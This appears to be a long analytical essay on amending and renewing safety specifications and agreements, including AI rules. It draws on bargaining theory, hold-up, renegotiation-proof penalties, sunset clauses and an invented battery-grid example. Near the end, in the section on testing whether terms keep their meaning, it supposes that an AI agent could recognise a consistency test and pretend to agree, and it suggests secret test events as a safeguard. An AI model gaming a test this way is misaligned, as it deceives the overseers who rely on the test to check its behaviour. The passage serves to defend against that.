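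The draft is inconsistent about the ordinary route for changing definitions. In Article III, the Director-General "proposes" changes, whereas in Article XIV the technical body "may change" the definitions. Either country on the Council could stop a change under both readings. But if a country's government were too distracted or divided to act, its inaction would block a change that needed approval and let through one that stood until vetoed.

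The draft also puts one of its most important numbers, the limit of $10^{24}$ operations, in the lowest tier. The limit appears among the definitions, and Article IV lets the technical body modify it. If neither Council member objected, the technical body could raise the limit a hundredfold without a formal amendment.

Because the Council has only two members, agreement is easier to reach, but other countries can be harmed by decisions they have no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. A country that objects to an amendment can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters. Article XIV has no special protection, so it can be amended by the same consensus as any other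 article. That matters little for now, because consensus is already the highest possible threshold.

Scher and colleagues cite Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for tiered rules, since it makes administrative and technical changes easier to adopt than amendments. They mention that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been formally amended. Its members have instead adapted it through review conferences every five years, and the draft calls for similar conferences every three years.

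### Documents with one author

Buchanan and Tullock point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if decision costs were all that mattered, the most efficient rule would be to let one person decide. AI companies already come close to this with the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models are each one company's document, though neither is a formal specification.

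OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of people from different parts of the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. OpenAI also collects public feedback and reports that it has made many changes as a result. Its staff reached real consensus more often than it expected, especially once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. That is encouraging for anyone drafting an amendment, although colleagues at one company have more in common than a grid operator and the owners of the batteries that its use wears out.

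The Model Spec also has tiers, but they determine whose instructions a model follows in a conversation. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its hard rules, and nobody outside OpenAI gets a say over the text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the same division of roles after the October revision, with OpenAI setting the boundaries and developers and users working within them.

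OpenAI announced that revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the whole document around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change was smaller than the new layout suggests. Outsiders can make that comparison because OpenAI publishes each version, but they can't block a change they dislike. The battery owners would need more than a right to comment, which would not let them keep the 45 °C limit.

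## Keeping later bargaining from undermining the agreement

A veto would let the owners keep the 45 °C limit, but it would also let them charge for their consent to a change that helps everyone. Say the operator of the invented grid can spend 6 on sensors inside the battery cells. With better readings, the controller could safely get more out of the batteries, which would be worth 10 to the operator and the owners together. But using the readings requires an amendment, and the owners' three delegates can block any amendment that needs seven votes. By the time of the vote, the operator has spent the 6 and can't get it back. If the two sides split the 10 evenly, the operator gets 5 and loses 1 overall. An operator that expects this won't buy the sensors, and the two sides miss a net gain of 4.

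*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) connects hold-up problems like this one with specialised assets, which are worth much more in one relationship than anywhere else. If the operator could resell the sensors for 4, it could get that much without a deal, so the two sides would bargain over only the remaining 6. The operator would get 4 + 3 = 7, enough to cover the cost.

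What each party gets if bargaining fails is its disagreement point. If the operator can secure $d$ without the owners' consent, and the owners would get nothing, an even split of the rest gives the operator

$$d + \frac{10-d}{2} = 5 + \frac{d}{2}$$

This is more than 6 if $d$ is more than 2, so the operator doesn't need a guarantee of its full costs.

Klein and colleagues also consider joint ownership. Here, the operator and the owners would each pay 3 for the sensors and get back 5. This is probably the simplest solution when both sides can see what the equipment costs. It is less useful when the investment is engineers' time or research, which one side can easily overstate. A merger would leave nobody to bargain with, but it would also remove the owners' separate consent, which is part of the agreement's protection.

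### Giving the investor something to fall back on

The parties might try to include a revision procedure in the original contract. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, found that such procedures face severe limits, because the parties can always cancel the contract and negotiate a new one. A remedy for hold-up therefore has to work even though the parties know they may bargain again.

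A longer term is one way to raise $d$. If the sensors last ten years and bring in 1 a year, and the operator keeps all of that income until the current terms expire in $T$ years, it gets $T$ plus half of the remaining $10-T$, or $5 + T/2$ in total. It will therefore buy sensors when the terms have more than two years to run, and otherwise wait for the next round of talks.

An option contract can protect the investment without needing a long term. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, let the seller decide whether to deliver, with one payment for delivering and another for not delivering. They prove that this leads to efficient investment in Moore and Hart's model if a court can verify delivery. On the grid, the owners could approve the amendment in advance and give the operator the right to supply the readings for a payment of 8, while the owners collect the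 10 in extra battery income. The operator and the owners would each make 2. If the owners instead held an option to buy the readings for 8, they could let it lapse and bargain the price down to 5.

The operator's option also has a weakness. If the contract checks only that readings arrive, the operator could fit cheap, useless sensors and still collect 8. Options therefore suit investments whose product is easy to test. A certificate is a good example because a proof checker can establish that it is valid, though not that it proves anything useful.

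In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem*, Hoppe and Schmitz tested option contracts in a laboratory with 490 participants, using investments that directly benefit the other party. Standard theory predicts that contracts are useless for such investments if the parties can renegotiate, but option contracts significantly increased the incentive to invest compared with no contract. One explanation is that people treat the contract as a reference point for what each side deserves, which would make it harder to bargain 8 down to 5 than the theory assumes.

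The parties can also choose default terms that will apply if later talks fail. If the default gives the investor $d_1$ and the other side $d_2$, the investor ends up with $5 + (d_1-d_2)/2$, so $d_1$ must exceed $d_2$ by more than 2 to make investing worthwhile. The investor must get this advantage only if it invests. If the default paid the operator 3 whether or not it bought sensors, the operator would be richer but would have no reason to buy them.

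### How long and how strict

*Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) works out what hold-up implies for the length and strictness of an agreement. Countries can agree on limits for greenhouse gas emissions but not on investment in green technology, which is hard to verify. A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so in the next round of talks the others press it to accept a lower limit. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey, cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

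A unit of technology costs $k$, and a fraction $q$ of it survives into the next period, so the country that bought it can buy that much less then. Let $\delta$ be the countries' discount factor per period. If the next period's limits are already fixed, the country keeps the whole saving, and the unit's net cost is $(1-\delta q)k$. If the $n$ countries will negotiate first, they all in effect share the saving, and the net cost to the investing country is $(1-\delta q/n)k$. With three countries and both $\delta$ and $q$ at 0.9, upcoming talks raise the net cost from $0.19k$ to $0.73k$, almost four times as much.

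Frequent short agreements can even leave every country worse off than having no agreement. Countries that expect a deal to reduce emissions have less reason to invest on their own. Harstad finds that short agreements are more likely to do net harm when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. The countries can't easily avoid this problem, because they all gain from negotiating once they have invested.

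Strict limits counteract hold-up, since a country allowed to emit only a little has to get its energy some other way. The best short agreement is therefore stricter than the best long one, and a long agreement should become stricter as it approaches its end. Limits still shouldn't be fixed forever, because nobody knows what they should be in the distant future. The best length gets shorter as uncertainty grows and longer as hold-up does more harm. If the parties can tie the limits to events that everyone can verify, as the grid agreement might with overheating warnings, uncertainty is no longer a reason to keep the agreement short.

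*Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the countries agree on limits that are deliberately too strict and relax them after they have invested. A country without green technology would suffer badly under the strict limits, so it has to accept poor terms to get them relaxed. Countries invest to avoid that position, and the result is the best possible outcome for the group. To an outsider, they would seem to keep making ambitious promises and then breaking them.

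This is hard to recommend for a safety specification. The model assumes that the countries are alike, that they all take part and comply, and that everyone harmed by emissions is represented in the talks. When a few firms relax a safety limit, much of the extra risk may fall on people who have no vote. Engineers who have to meet a limit may also take it less seriously if everyone expects it to be relaxed.

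A treaty's length also affects who joins. In a simple version of the climate model, at most three countries join, because a country that stays out benefits from the others' cuts for free. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) shows that hold-up can make larger treaties possible. If one expected member stays out, the others sign only a short treaty, hoping it will join next time. The short treaty discourages investment, so emissions stay higher, which also hurts the country that stayed out. That prospect makes joining more attractive, and the larger group can then sign a long treaty that avoids hold-up.

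The number of members depends heavily on the cost of new technology relative to the cost of using less energy. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the formulas in Harstad's survey allow up to 21 countries when that ratio is 1, but only four when it is 2. In Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), the effect disappears if countries can quickly install a sufficiently cheap technology, because a short treaty then does little damage and so deters nobody from staying out.

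### Old terms or a fresh start

Harstad concludes that an existing treaty is a better default for new talks than no treaty. The default also affects how the parties divide an unplanned gain.

Let $x$ be the operator's benefit and $y$ the owners'. At first they can agree on any terms with $x + y \le 10$, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The egalitarian solution, which Kalai (1977) analyses in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gives them the largest equal gains available. Both solutions give (5, 5). A better controller then expands the options to $x/20 + y/10 \le 1$, and this expansion favours the operator.

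| Solution | Bargaining from scratch | Bargaining from the old terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (10, 5) | (7.5, 6.25) |
| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |

If the parties bargain from scratch, the Nash solution maximises $xy$, and the operator takes the entire improvement. If the old terms stay in force until the parties replace them, the solution maximises $(x-5)(y-5)$, and the owners get part of the improvement. The operator will therefore argue that the new controller has made the old agreement obsolete, while the owners will insist that it still stands. The parties should settle whether the old terms stay in force before either of them knows which answer it will prefer.

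Keeping the old terms doesn't always encourage investment. If the operator had paid 3 to develop the new controller, it would gain 5 from fresh talks but only 2.5 from talks that started at the old terms, which wouldn't cover the expense. In Harstad's model, a country that has invested finds the old limits easier to live with. Here the old terms give the operator 5 whether or not it has invested, so they don't reward investment.

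Under the egalitarian solution, the parties have no reason to fight over the starting point. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* describes how the solution also lets parties who don't yet know whether their options will grow commit to an interim deal that is better for both, without changing the final outcome.

But the egalitarian solution requires a common unit of benefit. Rachmilevitch (2012) explains in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that the egalitarian solution treats the numbers as having a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay, whereas the Nash solution does not. If the operator reported its benefits in units half the size, all its numbers would double, and the egalitarian outcome, converted back into the old units, would move from (6.67, 6.67) to (4, 8). The Nash outcome from scratch would still be (10, 5). The operator and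 the owners could use money as their unit, but the city would find it harder to put a price on a night without power in a hospital.

### Penalties that the parties would cancel

Later bargaining can also undo the penalties that deter cheating. For example, two parties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might decide every month whether to comply or cheat. Each gets 2 if both comply and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

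The parties could threaten that after any cheating, both will cheat forever. A party that cheated would gain 1 this month and lose 1 in every later month, which is a net loss if $\delta$ is more than 1/2. Neither party would want to abandon the punishment alone, because complying while the other cheats yields 0 instead of 1. But both would gain if they agreed to resume complying, which would give them 2 each. If they expect to do that, cheating yields 3 now and 2 every month afterwards, so the threat does not deter it.

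Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, define a standard that rules out such threats. They start with plans from which neither party can gain by departing alone, whatever has happened so far. Such a plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never calls for a continuation that is worse for both parties than another of the plan's continuations. The standard is "weak" because the parties might still prefer to switch to a different plan. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same definition.

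A one-month penance meets the standard. The party that cheated complies for a month while the other cheats, and then both comply again. Cheating brings 3 this month and 0 the next, instead of 2 in each, so it gains nothing if $3 \le 2 + 2\delta$, or $\delta \ge 1/2$. The offender could refuse the penance and get 1 instead of 0 that month, but it would then have to do the penance the following month and get 0 instead of 2. It accepts if $2\delta \ge 1$, which is the same condition. The injured party doesn't want to cancel the penance, because it gets 3 that month instead of 2.

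In this game, the chance to renegotiate costs the parties nothing, since even permanent punishment needed a $\delta$ of at least 1/2. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, with showing this directly, and they warn that it is unusual. In general, the parties need a penalty that leaves the offender with less than the agreement promised, however it responds, and the injured party with at least as much as it was promised. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof that this is enough and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.)

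Some games have no such penalty. In Farrell and Maskin's example, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Two players who took turns winning would average 1/2 each, but no renegotiation-proof plan gives them more than the 1/3 they would get by choosing at random. However one player punishes the other, the offender's best reply earns at least as much as the punisher gets.

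On the grid, this is a reason not to punish the operator for breaking the rules by shutting down all the batteries for a month. The shutdown would also hurt the owners and the city, so all nine delegates might vote to skip it. The owners would be much less willing to waive a penalty that gave them a month of the operator's fees. However, Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions are right for three or more parties, because some parties could make a deal that leaves out the rest. For example, the operator might offer the owners a private payment to overlook a breach that mainly harmed the city.

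### What machine enforcement changes

Software can carry out a penalty automatically, so that the offender can't refuse it. This lets less patient parties rely on a longer penalty. A two-month penance deters cheating if $1 \le 2\delta + 2\delta^2$, which holds when $\delta$ is at least about 0.37. But an offender who was free to refuse would accept two months only if $2\delta^2 \ge 1$, or $\delta \ge 0.71$.

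A controller that holds both parties at 1 forever doesn't prevent joint forgiveness if they can unlock it together, because they will both sign an amendment that takes them back to 2. Anyone tempted to cheat knows this, so the threat isn't credible. Destroying the keys would make it credible, but the parties would then be stuck with every mistake in the specification, as with an unamendable clause.

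Even the one-month penance is a weaker deterrent if the parties can pay each other. They get 3 between them in a month of penance and would get 4 if both complied, so the offender can offer to pay the other party to skip the penance. If they split the extra 1 evenly, the offender gets 0.5 instead of 0, and the parties must be more patient for the penance to deter the original breach, with a $\delta$ of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

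Farrell and Maskin also describe a model by DeMarzo in which any party can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. In a class of two-party games, sufficiently patient parties can then sustain any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. Software could imitate this by giving every party a key that restores a penalty after the others have voted to waive it. But a party that the penalty would hurt has little reason to use its key. A regulator that loses nothing from the penalty would be a more reliable holder, provided its key could only restore penalties and not block other amendments.

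## Setting expiry dates and reviews

A party that likes the current terms has little reason to discuss new ones. On the invented grid, the operator could put off talks about a lower battery temperature limit for years by being busy. An expiry or review date in the agreement makes this harder. But these dates work in different ways, and the differences matter most when the date arrives and a controller is running real batteries.

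A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. A mandatory review requires them to reconsider the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force even if they never do. An event-triggered review starts when something happens, such as three overheating warnings in a row. A time-limited certificate puts an expiry date on the evidence that the controller complies with the rule, not on the rule itself.

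| Provision | What someone has to do | What the controller does on the due date |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The parties vote on renewal | Follows the default for a lapsed rule |
| Mandatory review | The parties examine the rule | Carries on as before |
| Event-triggered review | The parties examine the rule soon after the event | Carries on, unless the event also brings in temporary limits |
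| Time-limited certificate | Engineers verify the controller again | Switches to a fallback if it has no new certificate |

US law requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules every even-numbered year to check whether competition has made them unnecessary (Gersen, 2007, *Temporary Legislation*).

A certificate relies on a world model that can go out of date, so one based on two-year-old battery cells is weak evidence about the same batteries six years later. When a certificate expires, engineers have to update the model and run the verifier again. If the controller still meets the agreed limits, nobody has to vote, so certificates can expire much more often than rules.

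### How often to review

Suppose a full review costs $c$. The terms fit well just after a review, and then the yearly cost of misfit grows by $m$ each year as batteries age and demand shifts. Over $T$ years, the misfit costs $mT^2/2$ in total, or $mT/2$ a year. Spreading the cost of the review over the same period adds $c/T$, so the average yearly cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{mT}{2}$$

This is lowest when its derivative, $-c/T^2 + m/2$, is zero, which gives

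$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{m}}$$

With $c$ at £2 million and $m$ at £0.25 million, the best interval between reviews is four years, at an average cost of £1 million a year. Reviewing every two years or every eight would cost £1.25 million a year, so rough estimates of $c$ and $m$ are good enough. If better proof tools cut the cost of a review to £0.5 million, the best interval would fall to two years.

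The formula assumes that terms go out of date gradually, but a new fire hazard can appear overnight. Say one hazard appears every ten years on average, at a random time, and costs £5 million a year until the next review. This adds 0.1 × £5 million, or £0.5 million, to $m$, and the best interval drops to 2.3 years. A new hazard would still last for more than a year on average before the next review. An event trigger handles sudden hazards much better than a shorter schedule.

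Deadlines can also make bargaining more expensive. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied, in Gersen's account, that lobbying and factional struggle would break out as the date approached. If such a struggle adds £2.5 million to each review, the best interval becomes six years. The parties should also count any investment they put off because talks are coming. However, Gersen points out that opponents of a temporary law can save their effort for the renewal vote instead of trying to repeal it early, so it is unclear whether temporary laws cost more overall.

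A review is also less useful if the parties can't tell how well the terms have worked. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains but learn from experience. The more uncertain they are, the more likely they are to want a short agreement that they can renegotiate. But the case for renegotiation gets weaker as noise (variation in results that the agreement didn't cause) increases.

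Four years without a long outage would give the delegates almost no evidence that the controller meets the grid's outage limit. A controller with a true risk of 0.4 long outages per 1,000 years has a 99.8% chance of getting through four years without one, and a controller with ten times that risk still has a 98.4% chance. The delegates should therefore look at near misses and at errors in the world model's daily forecasts.

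### What happens if the date passes

If the parties miss a sunset date, the agreement can stop the controller, keep the old terms or bring in stricter ones. This default also sets the disagreement points for the talks, which are what each side gets without a deal. Suppose new terms would be worth 10 a year to the operator and the owners together, and the two sides split evenly whatever a deal adds to the default. Each side then gets the value it would have had under the default, plus half the difference between 10 and the two sides' combined default value.

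| Default | Without a deal: operator / owners | With a deal: operator / owners | Joint loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops | −2 / 2 | 3 / 7 | 10 |
| The old terms continue | 6 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 2 |
| Stricter terms apply | 2 / 3 | 4.5 / 5.5 | 5 |

If the specification expires before the parties agree on new terms, stopping the system favours the party that can best do without it. Here that is the owners, who can rent their batteries to someone else while the operator has to buy emergency power. Keeping the old terms favours the party they already suit, and in practice turns a sunset clause into a mandatory review. The talks may then drag on, because failing to agree does little harm. Stricter terms favour the owners, whose batteries are at risk, but by less than a shutdown would.

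If the batteries back up a hospital, a shutdown could cause the outage that the specification is meant to prevent, so stopping is not always the safest choice. Stricter terms are probably the best default for most safety specifications, provided that engineers certify a fallback for them before the agreement starts.

Research on legislatures also suggests that the default matters. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) models renewal and finds that it depends on the permanent policy underlying a temporary law and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes expiry as a bargaining tool because it makes a legislature's threat to veto an agency credible.

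Arms control treaties often have a more dangerous default, in which the limits themselves lapse. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026). The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. In September 2025, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal US reply. The US government wanted a new agreement covering China's arsenal and all of Russia's nuclear weapons, but China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

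Russia then said that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This fits the argument of *After the sunset* that temporary laws can still affect behaviour after they expire, but either country could exceed the limits without breaking a treaty. In November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

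An expiry date put pressure on both governments but did not produce a replacement. Under the grid agreement, the controller's permission to run should expire, but the limits should stay in force for as long as anything is running.

### Do expiry dates and reviews work?

States do use expiry dates. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* examines a random sample of international agreements and finds that the typical one has a finite duration, as do over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Her earlier test in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) found that states use finite durations more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when doing so is burdensome.

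Koremenos (2001) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as her main case. Its members didn't know how the treaty would divide the gains, so they agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995, they made it permanent. This is good evidence that expiry dates help cautious states to sign, but it doesn't show that they lead to better terms.

The record of US sunset laws is less encouraging. Gersen recounts that, from 1976 onwards, half of the states passed laws that would end agencies or regulations unless they survived a periodic review. The reviews took a lot of work for uncertain benefits, and the laws soon fell out of favour. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, concluded that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations that legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

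Gersen still recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because legislators can decide again once they have more information and the initial alarm has faded. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Even so, Congress has both dropped and renewed laws when they were due to expire. It let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law it had passed after the September 2001 attacks.

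A sunset clause may not make the original deal easier to reach either. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about laws with no sunset, a fixed sunset or a sunset that depended on an evaluation. The sunsets didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The owners on the grid therefore shouldn't assume that the operator will value an expiry date as much as they do.

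Research on investment treaties gives some support to event-triggered reviews. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that states renegotiate when they learn something new about the legal and political consequences of their commitments, and they study arbitration cases as one source of this learning. A scheduled date doesn't provide new information by itself, so the grid agreement could make its scheduled reviews more useful by requiring engineers to deliver an updated world model and a record of near misses before the delegates meet.

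### Review duties in AI law

The main AI rules in the EU and California rely on reviews. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will judge and control the dangers of their most capable models. As published in 2025, the code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate. Signatories must also give each update to the EU's AI Office (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

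California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though they don't have to list every change.

None of these duties affects a running model on the due date. A developer that missed its annual review would break the rules, but its framework would stay in force and its models could keep running. Developers can also revise their frameworks much more often than once a year. Zhu reports that the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026.

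### Testing whether terms still mean the same

Reviewers can approve every number in a specification and still miss a change in how the parties' software applies its words. The grid's formal definition of a long outage may stay the same while a software update changes which real events count as one. After the update, the operator's system might treat an outage as over when half a district has power again, while the owners' system counts it as ongoing until every house does.

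*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this problem. Two AI agents judge whether a term applies to each of a set of events, and a public ledger records their answers. The test counts how often they contradict each other when both give a definite answer, and uses this count to calculate an upper bound on the true rate of contradiction. The term passes if the bound is low enough and the agents both give definite answers often enough.

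If the agents never contradict each other in $k$ comparisons, the bound is

$$u = \frac{z^2}{k+z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Getting $u$ below 5% takes 52 comparisons. If the agents contradict each other once, it takes 87. The formula is an approximation and slightly too generous here, because a term with a true contradiction rate of 5% would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time. An exact calculation requires 59. The grid will never have that many real long outages, so the parties would have to use simulated ones or records from elsewhere.

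Schoenegger and colleagues propose repeating the test on a schedule with fresh events and withdrawing any term that fails. They simulated two agents with six colour words and changed how one agent used some of them. Without retesting, disagreement on the approved words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought it back to about 2%, but the average number of approved words fell from 4.4 to 3.5. In a separate trial with two small language models that moderated content, two of six terms passed, and using only those two cut disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%.

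Agents in conversation can stop using a word that fails, but a specification can't drop "long outage" without also losing the limit on long outages. If that term fails a retest, the controller should switch to its stricter fallback until the parties agree on its meaning.

Schoenegger and colleagues also sketch a way to restore a failed term, which they call renegotiation. The agent that has given more definite answers sets the term's meaning, and the other agent adopts it. That would be a poor rule for the grid, because a party could control a definition by having its software answer more often. Redefining "long outage" is an amendment, and the delegates should vote on it.

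The test also assumes that agents answer honestly. An agent that recognised the test could pretend to agree. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest random timing and secret test events as possible safeguards. Even honest agents could drift in the same direction, perhaps because both parties bought the same software update, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the change. The delegates could catch such drift by judging a set of cases themselves when they sign the agreement and including those cases in every later test.

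## Admitting newcomers and binding successors

The grid agreement will affect more people than the nine delegates who sign it. Another district may ask to join, or a company may buy the owners' batteries and take their place. The district can bargain before it accepts the terms, and the company can read them before it pays. But children born in the city will grow up with limits they had no chance to review, negotiate or vote on.

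### What a new party should get

Suppose the invented agreement lets the controller interrupt the power supply 12 times a year, and three districts share these interruptions equally. Each district values its four interruptions because each one saves it from buying emergency power at a peak price. A fourth district then connects to the grid, but the total stays at 12 because the parties consider any more unsafe.

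The new district could join on the existing terms, but those may be unclear. If the rule is "equal shares", every district now gets three interruptions. If it is "four each for these three districts", the new district gets none. If it is "four per district", the total rises from 12 to 16, which loosens a safety limit without anyone voting for it. Writing shares as fractions of a fixed total prevents that increase.

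The newcomer could also pay to enter. Say a district's first interruption each year saves it £40,000, and the next three save £30,000, £20,000 and £10,000.

| Arrangement | Each old district, per year | New district, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old shares kept | £100,000 | £0 |
| Three interruptions each | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Three each, and the newcomer pays £60,000 a year | £110,000 | £30,000 |

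Re-division costs the old districts a total of £30,000 and gives the newcomer £90,000, so any fee between those figures leaves nobody worse off. If the old districts bargain as one party and both sides split the £60,000 net gain evenly, the fee is £60,000.

A risk-averse newcomer would pay more. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, models a country's accession to the European Union as a bargain over the tariff it may keep. Under the Nash solution, the country keeps half of the full tariff if neither side minds risk, but only a third if the country is risk-averse, with a benefit that grows with the square root of the tariff. An equally risk-averse district would keep a third of the £60,000 gain and pay £70,000.

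A fee is easier to justify as a share of past costs. If the three old districts paid £1.2 million for the world model and the proofs, the newcomer could pay each of them £100,000, so that all four would have paid £300,000 each. Anything the newcomer paid above that would be a charge for letting it in.

Full rebargaining would give the new district a say on everything, including the 45 °C limit. But it would expose parties that have already invested to hold-up, and any existing party that regretted its deal could use the newcomer's arrival to reopen it. It seems better to admit the newcomer under the existing formula, charge it a share of past costs, and reopen only the terms its arrival affects.

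### Who makes room for the newcomer

A division rule is population monotonic if no incumbent gains when a newcomer arrives and the resources stay fixed. If $F_i(N)$ is what party $i$ gets in group $N$, and a larger group $N'$ shares the same resources, then

$$F_i(N') \le F_i(N) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } N$$

*Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) presents this condition as a form of solidarity. The newcomer has as good a claim as anyone else, so some incumbents will usually have to give something up, and none of the others should gain. The condition is also useful in practice, because an incumbent that gained from admissions would be tempted to recruit new members even when this hurt the others.

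The condition doesn't guarantee fairness to the newcomer. Equal re-division satisfies it, but so does keeping the old shares and giving the fourth district nothing. The condition also doesn't limit how much an incumbent can lose.

Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have got, is the only bargaining solution that satisfies population monotonicity and four other conditions. These require that the solution wastes nothing, treats the parties alike, doesn't jump when the options change slightly, and doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its benefit.

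*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) sets out a second theorem, which replaces the condition about units with a requirement that removing options the parties didn't choose must not change their choice. Only the egalitarian solution meets this theorem's conditions. Nash had already shown that his own solution is the only efficient and symmetric one that satisfies both this requirement and the condition about units. The parties therefore can't have all three properties in the table at once.

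| Solution | Works without a common unit | Ignores removed options | Population monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has its own drawback. Suppose the operator and the owners can choose any benefits $x$ and $y$ with $x/20 + y/10 \le 1$. The operator could get at most 20 and the owners at most 10, so the solution is (10, 5). If the owners persuade everyone to rule out any outcome that gives the operator more than 12, the solution moves to (7.5, 6.25), even though nobody was going to choose those outcomes.

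*Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (2021) gives a small example where the Nash solution fails the test. Three agents value four indivisible items as follows:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Item 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Before agent 3 arrives, agent 1 has items 1 and 3, agent 2 has items 2 and 4, and each agent's share has a value of 5. When agent 3 joins, it gets item 1, and agent 1 gets item 2 as a replacement. The value of agent 1's share rises to 6, while agent 2 is left with only item 4, which has a value of 3. Agent 2 therefore loses value both to make room for agent 3 and to improve agent 1's share.

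The failure depends on what the parties are dividing. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) finds that the Nash solution passes when there is one divisible good but can fail with two or more. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) proves that it also passes for one good whose parts differ, such as hours of battery time, as long as each party's value for a share is the sum of the values of its parts. A full specification covers several goods at once, including interruptions, battery wear and backup power, so the grid's delegates couldn't rely on either result.

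For indivisible items, the parties can take turns picking. *Picking Sequences* shows that such a rule passes if it always gives the next pick to the party with the fewest picks relative to its weight, under any of the standard ways of counting. A variant that also keeps each party's number of picks at its proportional share, rounded up or down, fails. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) finds other rules that pass when each extra item is worth either one unit or nothing to a party.

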